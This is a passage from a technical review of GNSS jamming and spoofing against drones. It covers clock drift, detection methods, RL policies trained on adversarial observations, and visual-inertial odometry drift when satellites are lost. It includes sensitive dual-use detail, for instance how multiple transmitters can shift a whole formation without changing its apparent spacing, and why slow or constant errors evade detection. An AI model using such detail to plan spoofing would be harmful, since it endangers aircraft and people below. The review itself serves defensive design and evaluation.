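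Radio links may also need accurate time, because some networks give each drone a slot in a repeating cycle so that two drones don't transmit at once. Suppose ten drones share a cycle of 100 milliseconds, with 10 milliseconds each. If one drone's clock jumps by 250 milliseconds, or two and a half cycles, it transmits five slots away from its own and interferes with a drone whose clock is correct. The others may then lose messages from both and have to rely on old positions. A network that takes its timing from its own radio signals would avoid this problem. There appears to be no public account of a drone formation failing in this way.

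### Slow drift and sudden jumps

Many systems use a satellite-disciplined clock, a local clock that the satellite receiver keeps correcting. Jamming cuts off the corrections, so the clock gradually drifts from the correct time. A rate error of 1 part per million adds up to 3.6 milliseconds in an hour. Spoofing can instead supply a false correction, which may make the clock wrong by a large amount at once if the software accepts it.

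The table shows how far these differences between two clocks would misplace a neighbour flying at 20 metres a second.

| Cause | Clock difference | Neighbour misplaced by |
|---|---|---|
| One transmitter captures two receivers 10 m apart | about 33 nanoseconds | less than 0.001 mm |
| Drift of 0.1 parts per million for 30 minutes | 0.18 milliseconds | 3.6 mm |
| Drift of 1 part per million for an hour | 3.6 milliseconds | 7.2 cm |
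| Drift of 100 parts per million for 30 minutes | 180 milliseconds | 3.6 m |
| False time jump on one drone | 0.25 seconds | 5 m |

The drift rates of 100 and 0.1 parts per million come from *High-Speed Motion Planning for Aerial Swarms in Unknown and Cluttered Environments* (2024), which gives the higher one as typical of modern computer processors. The drones in that work replan every 100 milliseconds, so at the higher rate their clocks could be almost two planning periods apart after half an hour. According to the paper, this can cause collisions. It recommends either synchronising the clocks regularly or using the more accurate ones, which need setting only once per mission.

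With a good clock, losing satellite time is a minor problem compared with losing satellite position. One minute after jamming begins, a clock drift of 1 part per million misplaces a neighbour by about 1 millimetre, while inertial drift can reach 90 metres. Clock drift matters more on long flights where cameras or maps have replaced satellite position but nothing has replaced satellite time.

The first row of the table also shows why false time may do little harm to a formation that a single spoofer has captured completely. Tippenhauer and colleagues calculated that the captured receivers' clocks differ by no more than the time a radio signal takes to cross the distance between them. The drones' clocks could therefore all be wrong and still match each other almost exactly. They would differ from a ground station's clock, and the drones would begin a scheduled manoeuvre early or late together.

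False time is more dangerous when it reaches only some drones, or when some reject it. A jump of a quarter of a second is then enough to halve a 10-metre gap. A jump of a minute would misplace a neighbour by 1.2 kilometres if a drone used the timestamp without checking it. Software that rejects messages with implausible times would prevent that error, but the drone would lose track of the neighbour.

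Whether a jump in satellite time reaches the flight software depends on where the software gets its time. PX4 doesn't timestamp its sensor readings with satellite time, but a drone running it could still have timing problems with its neighbours if it uses satellite time to stamp its messages.

### Learned policies and wrong timestamps

Nobody appears to have published a test of how a learned drone policy handles false timestamps. In the traffic simulation by Zongo and colleagues, all position reports arrive at the same time, with no delays, lost messages or unsynchronized updates.

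Researchers who move learned policies from simulation to real robots have long known that timing is a problem. *Fully Distributed Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists unsynchronised clocks among the difficulties, alongside sensor noise and differences between robots. In most simulators, every agent observes and acts at the same step, but real agents run on separate computers and don't automatically keep to a common step.

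Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, say that clock drift, slow sensors, uneven computing speed and radio delays cause vehicles to act out of step, which can severely degrade coordination. To address this, they used two ground vehicles that shared a learned policy and received a command five times a second. Each vehicle reported when it was ready, and one of them then signalled both to act. The researchers report no timing errors between the vehicles and no collisions in the real-world trials.

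The vehicles act on a signal rather than at a set time, so a false GNSS clock would not put them out of sync. But the method requires every vehicle to be ready and in radio contact before any can act, which is easier with two vehicles on the ground than with a large formation whose radio links are being jammed. The trials took each vehicle's position from an indoor camera system, so they did not involve satellite errors.

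Another learned controller, described in *An Encoded Corrective Double Deep Q-Networks for Multi-Agent Control Systems* (2026), calculates a message's age from its route. A message that comes directly counts as current, and each agent that passes it on adds one time step. The receiving agent then matches information from the same moment without synchronised clocks. The calculation depends on every relay taking exactly one step, so an unexpected delay could make old information look newer than it is.

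Tests with delays, such as those of Yu and colleagues, give some idea of what a timestamp error might do, because both can lead a policy to treat an old position as current. But those tests involved a single drone and its own sensors. A false timestamp could be wrong by far more than the delays they used. It could also make a message seem to come from the future, which a policy trained only with delays would never have encountered.

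## Detecting spoofing and training policies to withstand it

A designer can defend a drone at the antenna, in the receiver, in the navigation software or in the policy. A defence at the antenna protects all the later stages, but it needs extra hardware, and the limits on a cheap drone's weight, power and budget leave little room for it.

### Antenna arrays

An ordinary GNSS antenna receives signals from the whole sky. An antenna array consists of several small antennas, and a signal from one side reaches some of them slightly before the others. If two antennas are a distance d apart and a signal arrives at an angle θ from the perpendicular to the line between them, its phase at the two antennas differs by

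Δφ = 2πd sin θ / λ

where λ is the wavelength. The receiver uses these phase differences to estimate the signal's direction. It can then combine the antennas' outputs so that signals from a jammer's direction cancel out while most satellite signals remain.

An array of N antennas can cancel signals from at most N − 1 directions, so a four-antenna array can block at most three jammers in different directions. That may be too few over a city defended by 30 to 100 transmitters. The array also loses any satellite that lies in the same direction as a jammer.

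Arrays also help against spoofing, because genuine signals arrive from all over the sky, while signals from a single false transmitter all arrive from one direction, whichever satellites they imitate.

The antennas usually sit half a wavelength apart, which is 9.5 centimetres at the main civil GPS frequency. A square of four therefore takes up a plate 15 to 20 centimetres wide, and each antenna needs its own receiving channel. Zeng and colleagues list large arrays among the techniques that are hard to fit on drones with limited payload and computing power. They give the US Gray Eagle, a large military aircraft, as an example of a drone that carries an array.

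A simpler design surrounds the antenna with a metal enclosure, which can block signals from low angles, where ground jammers usually are. However, the enclosure also blocks satellites near the horizon and tilts with the drone. Another simple design compares the power at an ordinary antenna with the power at one pointing downwards. This detects a jammer on the ground at low cost but doesn't remove its signal.

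### Signal authentication

Authentication lets a receiver check that a signal's content came from a satellite. The American M-code is an encrypted military signal, so a drone with a civil receiver cannot use it. Galileo's Open Service Navigation Message Authentication adds cryptographic data to the civil broadcast that a compatible receiver can verify. It needs no extra antenna, so it suits a small drone better than an antenna array does.

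However, it verifies only the message and not the signal's arrival time, so it doesn't stop meaconing, the late rebroadcast of genuine signals.

A drone may also combine authenticated Galileo signals with unauthenticated GPS signals, which can still be false. Rejecting all unauthenticated signals leaves the drone with fewer satellites for calculating its position. Authentication also does not protect against jamming, which leaves no signal to verify.

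### Checks inside the receiver

A receiver already makes measurements that can reveal interference. Its automatic gain control adjusts amplification to suit the incoming power, and its carrier-to-noise ratio measures how clearly it receives each satellite. According to Zeng and colleagues, jamming is likely if the gain changes and the ratio falls. If the gain changes but the ratio doesn't, spoofing is more likely, because false signals can be as clear as real ones.

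The receiver can also measure how well an incoming code matches its own copy as it shifts the copy in time. The match normally rises and falls symmetrically, and an overlapping false signal distorts that shape. Reflections off buildings distort it too, so this check can cause false alarms in cities. A simpler check is to look for a sudden change in the receiver's clock offset, which can occur when the receiver switches from real signals to false ones.

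Published accuracy figures for spoofing detection look high. Zeng and colleagues describe one method based on signal clarity and frequency shifts. It was over 95 per cent accurate in drone experiments, with a 5 per cent false alarm rate. Another, which looks for distorted matches, reached 87 per cent on recorded test data, with a 1 per cent false alarm rate.

But even a 1 per cent false alarm rate can be too high in flight. A receiver that ran the check once a second would produce 36 false alarms an hour at that rate, and 180 at 5 per cent. A designer can require several alarms in a row before the drone reacts, but this delays the response to real spoofing.

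Machine learning can also identify interference. One neural network in the survey recognised four kinds of jamming with 98.9 per cent accuracy and a false alarm rate of 0.28 per cent. Zeng and colleagues warn that such detectors may perform worse on signals that differ from their training data. This distribution shift can also affect the policy that the detector is meant to protect.

### Comparing satellites with inertial sensors and cameras

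The navigation filter's innovation gate checks whether each satellite reading is consistent with a prediction, but earlier false readings may have influenced that prediction. A more independent check compares the readings with a second position estimate that satellite data never corrects.

Inertial sensors can provide that estimate for a short time. Suppose the false position moves away from the true one at 1 metre a second, and the inertial estimate starts with the correct position and velocity but has a constant acceleration error of 0.05 m/s². After 20 seconds, the satellite position is wrong by 20 metres and the inertial one by 10. After 40 seconds, both are wrong by 40 metres. From then on, the inertial error alone could cause a disagreement as large as the spoofing error. With an acceleration error of 0.005 m/s², the two errors become equal after 400 seconds.

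The alarm threshold therefore has to rise with time, which makes the check less sensitive. Zeng and colleagues cite vehicle experiments in which covert spoofing moved the estimated position by 157 metres in 100 seconds. Visual odometry, which measures movement from camera images, can keep a comparison useful for longer.

If two estimates disagree, a third can show which one is wrong, provided its errors are independent of theirs. Satellite, inertial and visual estimates aren't always independent, because many systems use inertial readings to calculate the visual estimate. A cheap drone may already carry a camera and inertial sensors, so the check may need only software. Zeng and colleagues say that makers of commercial drones prefer such methods because of their low cost and weight.

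### Comparing several drones' receivers

Drones in a formation can compare their reported spacing with a direct measurement of it, for example from radio ranging or a camera. If d is the measured position of drone 2 relative to drone 1, and p̂₁ and p̂₂ are their reported positions, the disagreement is

(p̂₂ − p̂₁) − d = e₂ − e₁

if the direct measurement is exact. This is the differential error, so the check would detect the collapse to a single point that one transmitter can cause.

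Ordinary GNSS noise limits how small an error can be detected by comparing two drones' positions. If each drone's position has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 metres along each axis, the difference between the two positions has a standard deviation of about 2.8 metres along each axis. A threshold of three standard deviations is then about 8.5 metres. A single comparison would detect a 10-metre gap along one axis shrinking to zero, but would miss the same change in a 5-metre gap. Averaging several comparisons would lower the threshold, as would any ordinary error that the drones share.

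An error shared by the whole formation cancels out in the subtraction, so this check can't detect it. Zeng and colleagues describe research in which several transmitters shifted an entire formation without changing its apparent spacing.

### A detector that monitors the critic

Panda and Guo look for gradual spoofing using the critic from the policy's training. In their simulation, the critic's values approached zero as the drone neared its goal on a normal flight but stayed low during spoofing. The detector looks for the point where the sequence of values changes.

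It uses a method called Bayesian online change-point detection. The run length, l, is the number of steps since the last change. The detector keeps a probability for each possible run length and updates all of them when the critic produces a new value, q:

P(run continues to l + 1) ∝ P(l) × (1 − H) × p(q | μ)

P(run restarts at 0) ∝ the sum over all l of P(l) × H × p(q | μ)

Here μ is the mean of the values in a run, and p(q | μ) is the likelihood of the new value if that run had continued, calculated from a normal distribution around μ. H is the designer's assumed probability of a change at any one step. After each update, the detector rescales the run-length probabilities so that they add up to 1. It raises an alarm if the most probable run length is at or below a set threshold.

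In these equations, the probability of a restart at zero always equals H, whatever the new value is. Evidence for a change builds up over the following steps, as a short new run predicts the values better than the long old one, so the method necessarily detects a change with some delay.

Panda and Guo don't report how long that delay is. Their text describes the accuracy as "approaching near-perfect rates" but gives no numerical error rates, and the results are otherwise shown in a bar chart. They compared the detector with three others over 20 test flights. Thresholds on signal measurements often missed the spoofing, as did the Page-Hinkley test, a standard method for detecting a change in an average. A neural network trained on normal sequences gave more false alarms.

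Twenty flights are too few to establish a low error rate. If a detector caught the spoofing in all 20, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The missing figure for detection delay matters just as much, because if the false position moves at 1 metre a second, every ten seconds of delay adds another 10 metres of error.

The simulated spoofing was also easier to detect than some gradual spoofing would be. The false position moved to a fixed point over 50 time steps and then stayed there, so the drone seemed stuck no matter how it flew. The critic's estimate would probably fall less if the false position kept approaching the goal as the drone flew.

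Other events can change the values too. A strong headwind or an unexpected obstacle lowers the reward a drone can expect, so it might set off the alarm even when the satellite position is correct. After any alarm, the drone needs another source of position or a safe way to end the flight. Panda and Guo leave switching to other sensors for future work.

### Training on worst-case observations

Zongo and colleagues train their traffic policy to keep drones apart even when some observations are false. The simulated drones follow two routes of about 10 kilometres each that cross and later merge. They are modelled on Amazon's MK30 delivery drone and cruise at 20 metres a second.

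The policy receives the true observation, S, with probability 1 − R and a false one, Ξ, with probability R. Each entry in Ξ differs from its true value by at most a fixed limit, κ. The limits are 60 metres for each horizontal coordinate, 2 metres a second for speed and 5 degrees for heading. The position limit comes from reported GNSS errors in cities, where buildings reflect the signals. It is much smaller than the shifts of several kilometres that Lima's operators describe.

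For training, the researchers want the false observation that would do the most harm. Finding it normally takes a repeated search at every step, but they replace the search with a formula. The critic's value, V, estimates future reward, and its gradient, ∇V, shows how V changes with each entry in the observation. If V changed in a straight line across the allowed errors, the worst observation would move every entry by its full limit in the direction that lowers V:

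Ξ = S − κ ⊙ sign(∇V(S))

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Suppose V falls by 0.001 for each metre that a neighbour appears further east. The formula then shifts the neighbour's apparent position 60 metres east, which lowers the estimated reward by 0.06.

Zongo and colleagues prove that, if the gradient of V changes smoothly, the formula's error in estimating the worst value is at most

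(L/2)‖κ‖²

where L limits how quickly the gradient can change. This bound is tight only when κ is small, and 60 metres is large compared with the 100-metre separation the drones should keep. The paper also acknowledges that no finite L exists where two linear pieces of its network meet, and gives a weaker bound for that case. The formula may therefore miss the most harmful observation.

The researchers first train an ordinary policy and critic on correct observations and freeze both. They then train a new policy on a mixture of true observations and false ones calculated using the frozen critic, with R set at various levels from 0 to 0.5. The reward always depends on the drones' true positions, so the policy gets no credit when the drones only appear to keep their distance.

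Two further penalties shape the new policy. One discourages it from acting differently on the true and false versions of the same situation. Without this penalty, the policy became much less safe once more than about half of the observations were false. The other discourages it from departing from the ordinary policy when observations are correct. When this penalty was removed, near collisions were frequent even if every observation was true.

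The researchers tested the finished policy over 100 simulated episodes. With correct observations, it was about as safe as the ordinary policy. Its near collisions stayed close to zero until about 35 per cent of observations were false, compared with 25 per cent for the ordinary policy. When 95 per cent were false, it had about 5 near collisions per episode, while the ordinary policy had 18.

Zongo and colleagues also prove a limit on the expected loss of future reward:

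loss ≤ (γR / (1 − γ)) × Q × √(2B)

Here γ is the discount on later rewards, Q is the largest possible size of the total reward, and B measures how much the policy's choices differ between true and false observations. With the paper's γ of 0.99 and R at 0.35, the first factor is about 35. The loss can't exceed 2Q in any case, so at these values the formula gives a tighter limit only if B is below about 0.0017. The paper doesn't give B for the trained policy, so the simulation is better evidence of the policy's safety than the proof.

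The result is stronger evidence about intermittent errors, such as those caused by signal reflections in a city, than about gradual spoofing, because Zongo and colleagues left persistent errors out of the simulation. Whether an observation was false was decided independently at each step, so even when 35 per cent were false, the chance of ten in a row being false was only about 1 in 36,000.

They also compared the new policy only with an ordinary one. Training with random position noise or with the slower search for harmful observations might have worked just as well.

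### Training on increasingly strong perturbations

*Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (Panda, Perrusquía and Guo, 2025) describes another training method, which is meant to prepare a policy for kinds of spoofing not seen in training. A simulated drone flies to a fixed goal among moving obstacles. It gets its own position from GNSS, and the obstacles broadcast theirs.

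The researchers start with a policy trained while a second network interfered with its actions. They then alter the policy's observations to make it perform worse, increasing the alterations in small steps. They aim to keep the critic's estimates stable as the alterations grow.

They measure stability with the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γQ(next step) − Q(this step)

where r is the reward just received and Q is now the critic's estimate of the total reward to come. The error is large if the estimate changes by more than the latest reward explains. At each stage, training reduces the difference between the current spread of errors and the spread at the previous stage. To calculate the difference, the program sorts both sets of errors, pairs them in order and averages the gaps. For the sets {1, 2, 6} and {2, 3, 4}, the gaps are 1, 1 and 2, and the average is about 1.3.

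This extra training took 2.35 hours on a desktop computer with a graphics card. It doesn't add any computation in flight.

In the main test, the position had a constant error for the whole flight. The 2026 version of the paper reports that the new policy completed 99 to 100 per cent of missions across 100 test flights, while the best of the other robust policies completed about 20 to 24 per cent. A policy with no training against attacks did better than several of these other robust policies. According to the abstract, it beat the best of them, though it still did much worse than the new policy. Training against one kind of false input can therefore make a policy perform worse against another.

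The 99 to 100 per cent success rate is the share of missions in which the drone reached its goal within 500 steps. Panda and colleagues warn that reaching the goal doesn't mean the drone avoided collisions. They don't state whether the drone's true position had to reach the goal or only its perceived one. If the perceived position was enough, a mission could end with the drone in the wrong place and still be counted as a success.

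The paper also omits the size of the error in this test. Two smaller experiments in the paper used a constant error of 0.05 units, while the reward counted a drone within 0.5 units of the goal as having arrived. If the main test used the same error, a drone that steered perfectly by its false position would still finish close enough to succeed by either measure, so the policy wouldn't have had to correct the error.

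But then the error would have been tiny compared with the flight, which was about 13 units long, so it would be hard to explain why the other policies failed so often. They may have been poor at the task even with correct positions. The paper doesn't report their success rates without spoofing, so the gap between 24 and 99 per cent can't be attributed entirely to resistance to false positions.

In a second test, the false position made obstacles seem further away than they were. Most policies still reached the goal, but the new policy's median number of steps was up to about 22 per cent lower than that of the best robust alternative. The new policy also had the smallest gap between its perceived and true minimum distances from obstacles, which Panda and colleagues interpret as a more accurate estimate of the danger.

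A simpler explanation for the smaller gap is that the simulation applied the false shift only near obstacles, so a drone that stayed further away would have been exposed to less of it. The policy had no other measurement it could use to correct its perceived distance.

The paper also includes a guarantee that performance loss under a new attack is limited if the critic's temporal-difference errors resemble those in the last stage of training. Designers can't rely on this for an attack they haven't seen, because they can't measure the errors it would cause.

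### Errors that the observations cannot reveal

The drone in this last simulation observes the goal's position relative to its own, each obstacle's position relative to its own, and the obstacles' velocities. If its true position is p and the error is e, it calculates

goal: g − (p + e)

obstacle: o − (p + e)

where g and o are the positions of the goal and the obstacle. A drone that was really at p + e, with no error, would observe exactly the same numbers. The policy is a function of those numbers, so it has to give the same command in both cases, even if the correct commands differ.

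Suppose two drones are flying to the same goal. The first is 100 metres due south of it, but its satellite position is 30 metres east of its true position. The second really is at that satellite position. Both calculate that the goal is 30 metres west and 100 metres north. The first should fly due north and the second 17 degrees west of north, but a policy cannot be trained to do both from the same input.

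Training can teach the policy which case is more common. If the errors in training point east as often as west, the average correction is zero, and the best the policy can usually learn is to use the reported position without correcting it. It could learn a correction if every training error pointed the same way, but that correction would be wrong for any other error.

A policy that remembers earlier observations could notice when its reported position jumps or stops responding to its commands, but memory would not help it detect an error that had been constant since take-off. A slow drift may also be ambiguous. If a drone tries to hover and its reported position moves east at 1 metre a second, the cause could be spoofing or a steady wind. Panda and Guo's detector has the same limit, because the critic gives the same value whenever the observation and action are the same.

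Training can still reduce collisions, since a single cautious action may be safe in every situation that fits the observation. In the traffic simulation of Zongo and colleagues, each drone's position can be wrong by 60 metres along both axes. If two drones' errors point in opposite directions, their relative position is wrong by up to 170 metres. They would have to appear 270 metres apart to guarantee that they are really at least 100 metres apart.

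That simulation had room for such a margin because drones entered each route at least 30 seconds apart, or 600 metres at cruising speed, although they came closer where the routes met. A formation with 10-metre spacing is too tight for that margin, and an error of several kilometres would exceed it in either case.

Flying cautiously can't get a drone to its destination either. If its true position could be anywhere within a few kilometres, no single heading leads to the goal from all of those places. The drone can use a depth image to detect a position error only if it also knows what it should see at the reported position.

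## Inertial and visual odometry when satellites are lost

A drone that loses its satellite position, or rejects a false one, can estimate where it is by odometry, which means adding up its movements since the last position it trusts. Visual-inertial odometry measures these movements with a camera and inertial sensors, so jamming and spoofing can't affect the measurements. But spoofing can corrupt the starting position. If gradual spoofing has shifted the estimate by 50 metres before the drone detects it, odometry carries that error through the rest of the flight, unless the software can return to an estimate from before the spoofing began.

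### From two images to a new position

*Real-Time Thermal-Inertial Odometry on Embedded Hardware for High-Speed GPS-Denied Flight* (Stone, Petersen and Peterson, 2026) describes a typical sequence of steps, using a quadrotor whose thermal camera takes 30 images a second.

The software first picks out features, which are small details such as corners that are easy to find again. It looks for each feature in the next image and discards those whose movement doesn't fit the movement of the rest. Meanwhile, it combines all the inertial readings between two images into one estimate of the motion. An optimiser then adjusts the drone's recent positions, velocities and orientations, the sensor biases and the distances to the features until they fit both the images and the inertial readings as closely as possible. In simplified form, the new position is

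p_new = p_old + R Δp

where Δp is the movement measured along the drone's own axes and R is the rotation that converts it to east, north and up.

A single camera cannot measure the length of Δp. If the camera moves sideways by a distance b, a feature at distance Z shifts in the image by about

shift = f b / Z

where f is the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 600 pixels, moving 1 metre past a tree 20 metres away shifts the tree by 30 pixels. Moving 10 metres past a tree 200 metres away gives the same 30 pixels.

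The inertial sensors provide the missing scale because they measure acceleration in metres per second squared. They help less in steady flight, when an accelerometer senses only gravity, as it does in a hover. Stone and colleagues therefore added a laser range finder that measures the distance to whatever is at the centre of the image. They found it especially useful in straight flight and in hover.

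### Why the error grows

Odometry calculates each position from the previous one, so an error in any step remains in every later position. If the drift is 1 per cent of the distance flown, the position is wrong by 100 metres after 10 kilometres. That flight takes 500 seconds at 20 metres a second. In that time, a position calculated from inertial sensors alone, with an uncorrected acceleration error of 0.005 m/s², would be wrong by 625 metres.

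Drift can be conveniently summarized as a percentage of distance travelled, but not every error grows in proportion to distance. A scale error does on a straight route. Random errors in individual steps partly cancel, so their total grows more slowly, while heading errors can make the position error grow faster than the distance. The software can use gravity to correct roll and pitch, but neither the images nor the inertial readings provide a north reference for correcting heading.

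Suppose the heading error starts at zero and grows by 0.2 degrees per kilometre. After 10 kilometres the heading is off by 2 degrees and the drone is about 175 metres to one side of its estimated track. After 20 kilometres the heading is off by 4 degrees and the drone is about 700 metres to the side, so doubling the distance has quadrupled the sideways error. A magnetometer limits this growth, and even a fairly poor one helps, according to Stone and colleagues.

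The shape of the route also affects the measured drift. On a closed loop, a drone that overestimates every distance by 1 per cent overestimates the outward and return legs equally, so the two errors cancel by the end. A low final error on a loop therefore doesn't guarantee a low error on a one-way flight.

### Drift in outdoor flights

The table gives errors from outdoor flights. The percentages are shares of the distance flown.

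| Aircraft | Height and speed | Distance | Sensors | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor (Stone and colleagues) | Low altitude; 30 m/s | 3.1 km | Thermal camera, inertial sensors, laser, barometer, magnetometer | 31.5 m at the end (1.0%) |
| Not specified (Train García and colleagues) | Not given | 36 km | Visual odometry | About 1% |
| Same flight | Not given | 36 km | Inertial system without camera | 4% |
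| Consumer quadrotor (Spagnolo and colleagues) | 110–120 m; speed not given | Areas hundreds of metres across | Camera only | 0.2–11% |
| Survey drone (same study) | 80–130 m; 3–12 m/s | Areas hundreds of metres across | Camera only | 0.1–6.5% |
| Helicopter (same study) | Not given | 28.5 and 37.4 km | Camera only | 4.7–23% |

The 36-kilometre figures come from *GNSS-Denied Architecture for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, by Train García, de Frutos Carro and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for UAV Navigation, which makes flight control systems. The figures are therefore not independent. They correspond to errors of about 360 metres with the camera and 1.4 kilometres without it. The 4 per cent drift without the camera is within the range reported for Russian weapons. The company's inertial system also uses airspeed and a magnetometer, which probably limit its drift.

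The company also flew a 10-kilogram electric aircraft at 15 to 30 metres a second during real jamming and spoofing at Jammertest 2025, a test event in Norway. The aircraft rejected the false position and kept to its route. It also compared its camera images with stored ones, so the flight doesn't show how far visual odometry alone would have drifted.

*Evaluation of Monocular SLAM Systems on High-Altitude Nadir UAV Footage* (Spagnolo, Dobrevski and Skočaj, 2026) tested systems without inertial sensors, so its results show the limits of cameras alone rather than of visual-inertial odometry. On the 37.4-kilometre helicopter flight, the best system's error averaged about 2.7 kilometres along the track, even after its estimated track was rotated, moved and rescaled to fit the true one. A drone in flight has no true track to fit to, so its error would be larger.

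Whether a drift of 1 per cent is acceptable depends on the mission. With an error of 100 metres, a drone may be able to return to the right area but not land on a pad. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (2025), by the team that won an international autonomous flight challenge, judges that odometry alone drifts too much over kilometres of low-altitude flight.

### Classical and learned visual odometry

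Spagnolo and colleagues tested systems for simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). SLAM adds a map to odometry, which lets some systems correct accumulated drift when the camera returns to a place it has already seen, but this does not happen on a one-way flight.

Recognising a place can also go wrong. On simulated flights of 57 to 84 kilometres over cities, two systems that tried it failed to stop the drift. One treated images taken 191 or 323 metres apart as showing the same place. The other rejected 93 per cent of its candidate matches and missed some real returns to places it had already visited.

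ORB-SLAM3, the classical system in the comparison, finds and matches features with hand-written rules and calculates the camera's motion by geometry. DROID-SLAM and DPVO use neural networks to match parts of the images and to estimate how reliable each match is, but they still calculate the motion by geometry. MASt3R-SLAM uses a network that predicts a 3D position for every pixel.

The networks' matches, reliability estimates and predicted depths can all become less accurate under distribution shift. The geometric calculation is not trained, but it will produce a wrong motion estimate if the matches are wrong. Developers commonly train learned SLAM systems on TartanAir, a set of images from simulated, aggressive drone-like flight. A camera pointing straight down at farmland from a helicopter produces very different images.

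MASt3R-SLAM had the lowest average error on the consumer drone's flights, at 0.5 per cent of the distance. On a 4.6-kilometre stretch of helicopter footage, its error was about 24 per cent, or 1.1 kilometres, while ORB-SLAM3's was 0.3 per cent, or 14 metres. Spagnolo and colleagues suggest that MASt3R-SLAM is sensitive to what is in the scene and how much its depth varies, which would fit distribution shift. But DPVO, which is also learned, did slightly better than ORB-SLAM3 on that stretch, so learning alone does not explain the failure.

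Classical systems can also be tied to particular conditions. Stone and colleagues tuned the thresholds in their feature tracker by hand, using more than 30 logs of fast flights. Those settings might work less well on a slower drone or with a different camera.

### Learned inertial models

A learned inertial model estimates movement without a camera. *Extended Model-Based Learned Inertial Odometry* (Kuruppu Arachchige and Kämäräinen, 2026) builds on an earlier method called IMO. IMO's network takes half a second of gyroscope readings and rotor thrust and predicts how far the quadrotor moved in that time. An extended Kalman filter uses the prediction to correct the drift in its inertial estimate, much as it would use a satellite reading.

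This works because a quadrotor moves by tilting and pushing air, so its thrust and rotation contain information about its motion. The network can also learn the training routes themselves. On agile indoor flights, IMO's average position error was 0.9 metres on routes it had seen in training and 9.0 metres on new ones. *AirIO* (2025) reports that earlier models also fit their training flights too closely and failed on unfamiliar ones.

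Part of the problem is that IMO receives its inputs in fixed world coordinates, so it can associate a compass direction with a particular part of a training route. Kuruppu Arachchige and Kämäräinen rotated a racing drone's recorded flights by 90 degrees, which changed the headings but not the manoeuvres. The error in the network's velocity estimate rose from 0.34 to 5.8 metres a second.

Their own model uses the drone's axes instead, so the rotation did not affect it. It also receives information about the torques that turn the drone. On the new indoor routes, it reduced average position error from 9.0 to 6.5 metres, but on familiar routes the error rose from 0.9 to 1.4 metres. The model can also make the navigation filter underestimate the uncertainty in its heading estimate, because the filter's equations treat the prediction as if it contained heading information.

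These errors can't be used to predict those in outdoor fixed-wing flight, because a fixed-wing aircraft produces lift with its wings and so has a different relationship between thrust and motion than a quadrotor. Wind is a problem for quadrotors too, because rotor signals are related to airspeed, which differs from ground speed in wind.

Changing the vehicle or the sensor's mounting can have a similar effect. In *MosaicIMU* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a model trained on data from vehicles, pedestrians, four-legged robots and drones had an average position error of 9.85 metres on data from a head-mounted sensor, which was not in its training set. Further training on such data reduced the error to 1.49 metres. The adaptation tests did not include a drone, but they suggest that moving a learned model to another airframe may require new training flights with a reliable reference position.

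### Conditions that break motion tracking

An ordinary camera needs enough light to find features, and smoke or fog can hide them. A thermal camera detects heat, so it works in darkness and can see through many kinds of smoke. But snow, rain and wet ground can make surface temperatures so uniform that a thermal camera finds few features, and an ordinary camera may then do better. Stone and colleagues describe these effects but don't measure drift separately in darkness, smoke or snow.

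Thermal cameras also stop producing usable images for 0.25 to 1 second while they recalibrate. At 30 metres a second, a drone flies 7.5 to 30 metres in that time on inertial sensors alone. The software on Stone and colleagues' quadrotor can postpone recalibration until the drone slows down, for up to two minutes. Cold weather can leave a fixed pattern of noise in the image even after recalibration, and the tracker may follow that noise as if it were part of the scene.

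Over water, the tracker may follow waves or reflections that move independently of the ground. There seem to be no recent measurements of drift over open water. The evidence is better for bare or uniform land, which offers few distinctive features. On the survey drone's hardest valley flight, the five camera-only systems had errors of 3.7 to 6.5 per cent. On its easiest airport flight, four of the five had errors of about 1 per cent or less. The flights were at similar heights but followed different routes, so texture may not account for the whole difference.

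Repetitive walls cause similar trouble indoors. In *Not Losing Your Way* (D'Angelo, Corrado and colleagues, 2026), a drone dropped markers on the floor or marked walls when its odometry had too few features. In corridor tests, the complete system reduced position error by about 35 per cent. Placing markers is impractical over kilometres of farmland. In simulation, slower flight also made the odometry's error less likely to grow out of control, but a fixed-wing drone can slow down only so far before it stalls.

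Motion blur is worst when a drone flies fast and low. A thermal camera's pixels take about 5 to 15 milliseconds to respond to a change in heat. If a drone flies at 30 metres a second, 20 metres above the ground, the image from a downward-facing camera with a focal length of 600 pixels smears by about 9 pixels in 10 milliseconds. At 100 metres, the smear is less than 2 pixels. Stone and colleagues' flight at 30 metres a second shows that tracking can work despite some blur, but not how much the blur adds to the drift.

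Vibration corrupts inertial readings. If a sensor takes 120 readings a second, a vibration at 119 cycles a second can look like a slow movement at 1 cycle a second. Stone and colleagues avoided this by taking 1,200 readings a second and filtering out the fast vibration before reducing the rate to 120. On one 4-kilometre flight with many abrupt turns, this reduced the final error from 150 to 31 metres, or from 3.6 to 0.75 per cent of the distance flown. They replayed the same flight log both ways, so the improvement on that flight came from the processing, but they made this comparison for only one flight.

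Steady flight at high altitude reduces parallax, the change in a feature's direction as the camera moves. When a drone moves 10 metres horizontally, the direction to a point 100 metres below changes by about 6 degrees, but the direction to a point 1,300 metres below changes by only about 0.4 degrees. At 1,300 metres, a small sideways movement shifts the whole image in almost the same way as a small tilt. A narrow field of view makes the movement and the tilt even harder to distinguish.

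Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ROVO*, simulated a camera at 1,300 metres with errors of 3 pixels in the feature positions. A standard method estimated the camera's rotation to within 1.65 degrees on average, but its estimate of the direction of travel was wrong by 25.6 degrees. On real images from a light aircraft flying 356 to 825 metres up, ORB-SLAM3 tracked only 8 per cent of the images and restarted 21 times. The test used only one of the 25 images recorded each second, so large changes between images may have contributed to the failures.

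Song and colleagues' alternative uses only cameras and estimates only rotation. It tracked 99 per cent of the images, but it provides orientation and no position, so the drone needs another way to measure its speed. Gyroscopes measure rotation independently of the cameras, so a visual-inertial system should be better at separating tilt from sideways movement. It still needs a scale, which a height sensor can supply. Over flat ground, a 5 per cent error in height then produces an error of about 5 per cent in the estimated speed.

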